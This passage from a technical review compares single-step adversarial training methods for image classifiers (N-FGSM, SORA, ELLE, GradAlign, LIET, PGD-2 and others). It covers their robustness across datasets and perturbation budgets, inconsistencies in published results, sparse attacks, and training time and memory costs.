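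Changing the network can also make a remedy unnecessary. On Tiny ImageNet, plain FGSM scored 0.00% with PreActResNet-18 but 14.21% with SENet-18, about a point below N-FGSM. In the N-FGSM paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM stayed robust at 8/255 on VGG-16, an older design without ResNet's shortcut connections, and collapsed only at 10/255.

SORA avoided catastrophic overfitting on every convolutional network tested, but it wasn't always the most robust method. With WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy was six percentage points higher.

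ELLE's penalty can cause numerical overflow on wide networks. It squares a gap in the loss, and *SORA* gives 10²⁰ as an example of how large the result can be. With the recommended weights of 4,000 to 20,000, overflow often ruined WideResNet training runs. The comparison therefore used a weight of 1,000, but ELLE still failed.

ELLE's CIFAR-10 results on the wide network are consistent with one robust run at about 41%, one collapsed run at 0%, and one run at 10%, the score for giving every image the same label. On CIFAR-100, even clean accuracy averaged only 2.17%. ELLE's developers trained a wide network for 200 epochs without such a failure, so the problem may depend on the implementation.

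### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, instead of applying local filters. The small transformer in *SORA* rarely collapsed on CIFAR. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.04% / 21.91% | 23.01% / 8.28% | 56.96% / 8.02% |
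| RS-FGSM | 42.71% / 22.21% | 26.84% / 8.77% | 45.85% / 7.24% |
| GradAlign | 43.42% / 21.93% | 26.98% / 8.64% | 32.31% / 11.34% |
| N-FGSM | 36.56% / 21.52% | 22.53% / 8.42% | 51.89% / 7.47% |
| SORA | 37.48% / 21.71% | 22.98% / 8.31% | 76.70% / 25.74% |

When a transformer was trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, plain FGSM did about as well as any remedy. PertAlign, SORA's measure of gradient agreement, stayed close to 1 during training, whereas it can fall to about 0.7 in ResNets. This suggests that the transformer's loss remained nearly linear.

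Transformers may still be vulnerable to catastrophic overfitting. These networks fit CIFAR-10 poorly, with about half the robust accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet, so they may not have learned to exploit the attack. On PathMNIST, the transformer trained with plain FGSM had 82.40% accuracy under FGSM and 8.02% under AutoAttack, which is the usual sign of a collapse. ELLE and N-FGSM with AAER both ended at exactly 18.64% under every test, so those networks gave every image the same label. SORA did better, but not as well as two-step PGD training, which reached 43.09%.

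### Results that cannot be right

Some of the published figures for AAER are inconsistent. For N-FGSM with AAER on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, *SORA* lists 23.13% average accuracy under PGD-10 but 43.96% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so accuracy under it can't plausibly be 21 points higher. The clean and PGD-10 figures are consistent with two runs that gave every image the same label and one that trained normally, so the true AutoAttack average is probably about 21%. The 43.96% figure is also the average for N-FGSM without AAER on that network. The CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18 have a similar problem.

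On PathMNIST with PreActResNet-18, the AutoAttack averages for N-FGSM with and without AAER are 1.89% and 1.90%, although their clean accuracies differ by more than six points. This may be another copying error. The two methods also agree in nearly every figure on TissueMNIST, but this is expected if the attack never lowers the loss, because AAER's penalty is then zero and training with the same seed gives the same network.

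### Can retuning rescue the failures?

The SORA paper also tests other settings for five methods on PathMNIST. It measures only PGD-10 accuracy, so the true robustness is probably lower than these figures.

| Method | Settings tried | PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | Penalty weight from 0.2 to 1 | 0.19% to 8.65% |
| ZeroGrad | Share of gradients removed from 35% to 90% | 0.86% to 16.42% |
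| N-FGSM with AAER | Several penalty weights | Up to 32.58% |
| N-FGSM | Several noise and step sizes | 0.82% to 37.08% |
| ELLE | Penalty weight from 1,000 to 20,000 | 38.82% to 44.21% |

No tested setting of GradAlign or ZeroGrad worked on PathMNIST. The search covered almost the whole useful range for ZeroGrad, but it only tried GradAlign weights up to 1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed a weight of 2.5 on SVHN at the same perturbation budget, so a larger weight might still work here.

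Halving N-FGSM's attack step on PathMNIST raised its PGD-10 accuracy from 18.84% to 37.08% and its clean accuracy from 74.86% to 85.16%. Adding more noise hardly helped, although it had made N-FGSM work on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, halving the step lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84% and raised clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

*SORA* treats this trade-off as a serious defect because a method that needs several trial runs is no longer fast. That objection is fair for someone who can do only one run, but the shorter step's performance on CIFAR-10 doesn't matter to someone who trains only on PathMNIST.

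The case against ELLE is weaker. According to the paper, no setting suits both datasets, but with a weight of 4,000, ELLE reached 43.08% robust accuracy on PathMNIST, about the same as SORA, and lost only 0.8 points of PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10.

SORA can also fail on PathMNIST with the wrong settings, as the tests of its numerator showed. Across the 27 combinations of settings tested, its PGD-10 accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% on PathMNIST, compared with 44.87% to 49.59% on CIFAR-10.

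### Larger perturbation budgets

At perturbation sizes above 8/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and SORA kept working while two other methods failed. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.64% / 48.22% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
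| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

The MultiGrad figures at 8/255 come from the main CIFAR-10 results because the published comparison of perturbation sizes repeats MultiGrad's AutoAttack accuracy in the PGD-10 column.

At 16/255, SORA's robustness was two points lower than N-FGSM's, but its clean accuracy was more than six points higher. Its step rule may explain this. The longest allowed step grows with the perturbation budget, but the constant in the rule's numerator apparently stays at 0.02. If so, SORA takes its longest step at 16/255 only when the slope at the end of the attack is at least 84% of the slope at the start, compared with 68% at 8/255. SORA would therefore take shorter steps relative to the budget when the budget is large, which usually favours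 clean accuracy.

These results don't include AutoAttack. In earlier experiments at 16/255, it lowered N-FGSM's accuracy by about eight points more than PGD did, so the figures in the last column are probably too high for both methods.

An attacker may also use a different perturbation size from the one used in training. *SORA* tested networks trained at 8/255 against PGD at several other sizes. Methods with high clean accuracy did best against small perturbations but lost robustness fastest as the perturbations grew. ATAS's accuracy under attack fell from 74.26% at 3/255 to 16.59% at 13/255, while N-FGSM's fell from 69.08% to 27.94% and SORA's from 68.97% to 28.45%.

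### Full ImageNet and other limits on the attack

There is little evidence on ImageNet. In the single run on ImageNet-100, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, N-FGSM with AAER 17.18% and N-FGSM 15.52%, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.00%. The full-ImageNet results described earlier mostly come from the developers of each method. These results also use perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 6/255, at which plain FGSM sometimes stays robust.

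Almost all of this work limits the largest change to any pixel value. The perturbation can instead be limited by its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of its absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). The N-FGSM paper found that FGSM-style training collapses under both limits, though usually at larger budgets than researchers normally test, and that N-FGSM's noise prevented this collapse. An ℓ2 version of SORA reached 53.72% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, but without other methods for comparison, this doesn't show whether the remedy was needed.

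### Sparse attacks defeat most remedies

A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tuned each existing remedy, then tested it and their own method against such attacks. The table gives the accuracy of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack, a strong ensemble of sparse attacks, when the attacker can change 20 pixels.

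| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-step sparse training | 0.0% |
| The same with N-FGSM's noise | 0.3% |
| GradAlign | 0.0% |
| ATTA | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 0.1% |
| NuAT | 51.9% |
| Method by Zhong and colleagues | 63.0% |

The collapse has a different cause here. Under the usual limit, a collapsed network often fails partway along the attack step, so a shorter step can expose the weakness. Zhong and colleagues tested for this pattern in a network trained on 20-pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 77.5% on clean images, at least 69.1% at every point they tested along the step, and 90.4% at the end. Yet Sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The training attack had perturbed the wrong pixels, and changing the step length could not fix that.

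Sparse perturbations can also change abruptly from one weight update to the next. Zhong and colleagues train with attacks on up to 120 pixels, or 360 colour values, each of which can change by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two such perturbations with no pixels in common can differ by 720 in total, whereas two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image under the usual limit of 8/255 can differ by at most 3,072 × 16/255, or about 193. A small change in the weights can therefore produce a very different training example, which makes the training loss rough. Even 20-step sparse training collapsed unless each attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network.

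Their method makes the loss smoother. It trains on clean and attacked images together, penalizes differences between the network's outputs on them, and replaces the fixed labels with soft ones based on the network's earlier predictions. Ordinary label smoothing left one-step training at 0.0%, but soft labels of this kind raised it to 29.3%, and adding N-FGSM's noise raised it to 43.8%. NuAT's success fits this explanation, since NuAT also penalizes changes in the outputs.

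With the same additions, 20-step training on CIFAR-10 reached 65.5%, only 2.5 points more than the one-step method. The gap was much wider on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, where the best one-step network reached 67.8% and the best 20-step network 77.6%.

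## What do the remedies cost compared with multi-step training?

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM takes a little over a quarter of the time that multi-step training takes, and its robust accuracy is 2.7 points lower. LIET takes a little over a third of the time, and its robust accuracy is within half a point of multi-step training. GradAlign saves only a fifth of the time on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet it takes longer than multi-step training. These savings assume that the first run succeeds. Four N-FGSM runs take longer than one multi-step run. Two-step PGD training is another alternative to the single-step methods, and it takes much less time than the usual ten-step version.

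### Passes, time and memory

The table lists the number of passes per batch, along with the time and peak memory that Pan and Yao measured in their 100-epoch runs. The pass counts come from *SORA*, except those for LIET and FGSM-PGI, which follow from the steps of each method.

| Method | Forward / backward passes | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 memory | Tiny ImageNet time | Tiny ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
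| Plain FGSM | 2 / 2 | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB | 8,109 s | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 3 / 2 | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 3 / 2 | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
| NuAT | 4 / 2 | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB | 15,309 s | 6.58 GB |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 2,943 s | 2.50 GB | 19,270 s | 8.85 GB |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |
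| PGD-AT-WA | 11 / 11 with ten steps | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |

Small differences in training time are weak evidence that one method needs less computation than another. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM with the AAER penalty finished 16% sooner than N-FGSM alone, even though it does the same computation and also has to compute the penalty.

PGD-AT-WA took about 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM, but ten attack steps would need 5.5 times as many passes. Pan and Yao don't state the number of steps. They may have used fewer than ten, or part of each run's time may not depend on the attack. Weight averaging itself lengthened multi-step training on CIFAR-10 by only about 1%.

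Multi-step training needs no more GPU memory than FGSM, because its steps run one after another and each passes only the current perturbation to the next. Switching from PGD to a single-step method therefore saves no memory, and switching to ELLE or FGSM-PGI uses more.

### Why pass counts can mislead

Training time is roughly proportional to the number of forward and backward passes when all the passes are ordinary ones. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Propagation is Better*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with several methods. Standard training, with one forward and one backward pass per batch, took 26 minutes. RS-FGSM, with two of each, took 51 minutes, and two-step PGD training, with three of each, took 77 minutes.

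GradAlign doesn't fit this pattern. Judging by its count of three forward and two backward passes, it should take about 25% longer than N-FGSM, but on CIFAR-10 it took 2.9 times as long. The count is too low, because GradAlign needs the input gradient at two points as well as the weight gradient, which takes at least three backward passes. The last pass is also unusually slow, because double backpropagation sends it through the recorded operations of the other two. In the 2023 timings by Jia and colleagues, GradAlign took 178 minutes, about as long as seven ordinary pairs of passes, which is also how long PGD training with six steps would have taken.

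ELLE's count of three forward passes understates the work, which is closer to five passes because one of the three processes three random points for every image. ELLE took 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. Its developers had measured only 1.24 times as long on CIFAR-10.

The difference between datasets probably arises because CIFAR-10 images are too small to use a graphics card's full capacity, so extra points in the same pass take little extra time. Tiny ImageNet images have four times as many pixels and leave less spare capacity. GradAlign's time relative to N-FGSM also rose, from 2.9 times on CIFAR-10 to 4.4 times on Tiny ImageNet. PGD-AT-WA's relative time barely changed, because PGD adds more passes of the usual size instead of making each pass larger.

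### Stored perturbations fill the memory

FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 GB on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM, because it keeps a perturbation for every training image. The benchmark trains on 98,000 images with 12,288 pixel values each. At four bytes per value, one set of perturbations takes

$$98{,}000 \times 12{,}288 \times 4 \approx 4.8 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 4.8 GB. The gradient memory in FGSM-MEP is the same size, so the two together account for about 9.6 GB of the 14 GB difference.

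This memory grows with the number of images and their size. On ImageNet-100, which has 117,000 training images of 224 by 224 pixels, one set of perturbations would take about 70 GB. A program could keep the perturbations in main memory, but would have to move them to the graphics card for each batch. ATAS also stores a perturbation for each image, and *SORA* had to leave ATAS out of its Tiny ImageNet experiments because it did not fit on the graphics card.

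LIET avoids the problem by keeping one pattern per class. FGSM-UAP shares its starting perturbations among images and also needs only 4.6 GB on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.65 points below FGSM-PGI's.

### What does the extra time buy?

On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 11 minutes longer to train than N-FGSM and raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.8% to 50.0%, a rate of about 5 minutes per percentage point. PGD-AT-WA takes another 74 minutes and reaches 50.5%, a rate of about two and a half hours per point. That half-point gain is no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test images, so it may not be worth any extra training time.

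On Tiny ImageNet, the methods that took longer to train were no more robust. LIET reached 19.9% robust accuracy in 11,463 seconds, while PGD-AT-WA reached 19.8% in 28,573. GradAlign reached only 17.9% in 35,944 seconds, so it was both slower and less robust than the multi-step training it is meant to replace.

PGD-AT-WA takes 2.7 times as long as LIET on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. The relative saving hardly shrinks, and the absolute saving grows from 74 minutes per run to almost five hours. Pan and Yao nevertheless conclude that the advantage of single-step methods narrows on Tiny ImageNet.

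They recommend another method, FGSM-RS-CS, when computing time is the main constraint. It is a version of RS-FGSM designed to make training converge more smoothly. On CIFAR-10 it reached 48.6% in 1,824 seconds, slightly better than N-FGSM in both robustness and training time. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it took 10,000 seconds, nearly a quarter longer than N-FGSM, and was no more robust.

Pan's weight-reset method takes longer than LIET but less time than multi-step training. It requires a third forward pass to get the network's outputs on clean images. Pan reports 1.05 hours per CIFAR-10 run, compared with about 2 hours for PGD-AT and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster single-step methods.

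### Two-step PGD training

Comparing single-step methods only with ten-step PGD makes them look better than they are. Jia and colleagues found that two-step PGD training (PGD-2) took 1.5 times as long as RS-FGSM, as expected from its number of passes, and less than half as long as GradAlign. The final PGD-2 network was also more robust than GradAlign's, with 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 42.6%.

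The *SORA* experiments compare PGD-2 with the newer single-step methods. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for PreActResNet-18.

| Dataset | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.05% / 43.95% | 79.90% / 43.83% | 83.78% / 42.30% | 79.37% / 46.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.43% / 21.75% | 54.74% / 21.56% | 58.65% / 20.72% | 53.57% / 22.88% |
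| PathMNIST | 74.86% / 1.90% | 84.88% / 35.54% | 83.49% / 40.84% | 77.62% / 50.70% |
| TissueMNIST | 57.47% / 48.15% | 58.86% / 47.06% | 59.40% / 46.75% | 57.75% / 48.56% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD-2 is 1.7 points less robust than N-FGSM, but its clean accuracy is almost 5 points higher. The step size probably explains much of this trade-off. PGD-2 started from uniform noise and took two steps of 4/255. If both steps move a pixel value the same way, the result is identical to a single RS-FGSM step of 8/255, for which the root mean square change is 0.82ε, compared with 1.53ε for N-FGSM. A longer step might make PGD-2 more robust and lower its clean accuracy, as it did for RS-FGSM and N-FGSM, but these experiments didn't test one.

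On PathMNIST, PGD-2 was more robust than every single-step method on all four convolutional networks, beating the best single-step result by 3.4 to 6.9 points. Its results also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points on PreActResNet-18, compared with 1.55 for SORA.

The benchmark by Pan and Yao doesn't include PGD-2. If training time there scaled with the number of passes, PGD-2 would take about 2,900 seconds on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as NuAT and slightly longer than LIET. The most useful missing comparison would be PGD-2 with weight averaging and the benchmark's other settings, because it would show whether LIET's penalty and label patterns help more than a second attack step.

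### Free adversarial training

Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, saves time by using every backward pass twice. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch and compute the loss at the images plus the current perturbation.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other.
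4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Free training needs m pairs of forward and backward passes for each batch, so it is fast only if the number of epochs is divided by m. The *SORA* experiments used m = 8 and 10 epochs, or 80 pairs of passes per image, compared with 60 for N-FGSM over 30 epochs. When Jia and colleagues kept all 110 epochs with m = 8, Free training took 215 minutes, longer than GradAlign, and reached only 41.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

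N-FGSM has largely made Free training obsolete. In the Pan and Yao benchmark, the two took almost the same time on CIFAR-10, but N-FGSM reached 47.8% and Free training 44.3%. On Tiny ImageNet the gap was more than 5 points. Free training did better than N-FGSM on PathMNIST with PreActResNet-18, but PGD-2 beat Free training there by 9 points.

*Fast Propagation is Better* reduces the computation in each pass by skipping randomly chosen blocks of layers, and it gradually skips fewer of them as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, training took 45 minutes, compared with 51 for RS-FGSM, and the final network reached 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack without collapsing. The 12% saving in time is much less than the 30% given in the paper's introduction.

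### Tuning and failed runs

On CIFAR-10, one PGD-AT-WA run takes as long as

$$\frac{7{,}027}{1{,}941} \approx 3.6$$

One multi-step training run uses as much compute as 3.4 N-FGSM runs on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet. The ratio is 2.7 for LIET on CIFAR-10 and only 1.25 for GradAlign, so running GradAlign twice takes more compute than one multi-step run.

Suppose that someone makes t trial runs to find good settings and then trains n final networks. N-FGSM is cheaper than multi-step training with known settings if

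$$t + n < 3.6\,n, \quad\text{or}\quad t < 2.6\,n$$

That allows two trial runs for a single final network, or seven for three networks with different seeds. The ratio against PGD-2 is only about 1.5, so the number of trial runs has to be less than half the number of final networks, which rules out even one trial run for a single network.

Tuning N-FGSM can take more computation than one PGD-10 training run. On PathMNIST, *SORA* reports results for seven combinations of noise and step size. Each run needs two pairs of passes per batch, so the seven together need 14, compared with 11 for one PGD-10 run. The best combination reached 37.1% accuracy under the PGD-10 attack, while PGD-2 training reached 47.5% and PGD-10 training 54.5%.

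This comparison assumes that multi-step training needs no tuning, but PGD training is also sensitive to settings such as weight decay. If both need the same number of trials, single-step training keeps its full speed advantage, and the total time saved grows with each trial.

Unreliable methods also take longer than their single-run times, because collapsed runs have to be repeated. If each run collapses with probability q, the expected number of runs is 1/(1 − q). Without resets, Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. At that rate it would take two runs on average, or 2.1 hours, which is slightly longer than PGD-AT. The reset rule adds almost no time, so it would halve the expected total if it worked every time. Anyone who relies on restarts also has to test each network with a strong attack to find out whether it failed.

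### When does single-step training still pay?

Single-step training is most worthwhile on ordinary photographs at 8/255, where N-FGSM and LIET work with published settings. The time saved matters most to people who train many networks, for example to compare designs or to retrain a classifier whenever new data arrives. The saving also grows with the size of the task. On Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM takes 5.7 hours less per run than PGD-AT-WA and loses about one point of robustness.

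For a single network on an unfamiliar kind of image, PGD-2 is usually the better first choice, since it takes less time than two N-FGSM runs and performed much better on PathMNIST. When computing time is not a major concern, even *SORA* suggests multi-step training. At large perturbation budgets, such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD-2 is a poor substitute for N-FGSM because some PGD-2 runs collapse.
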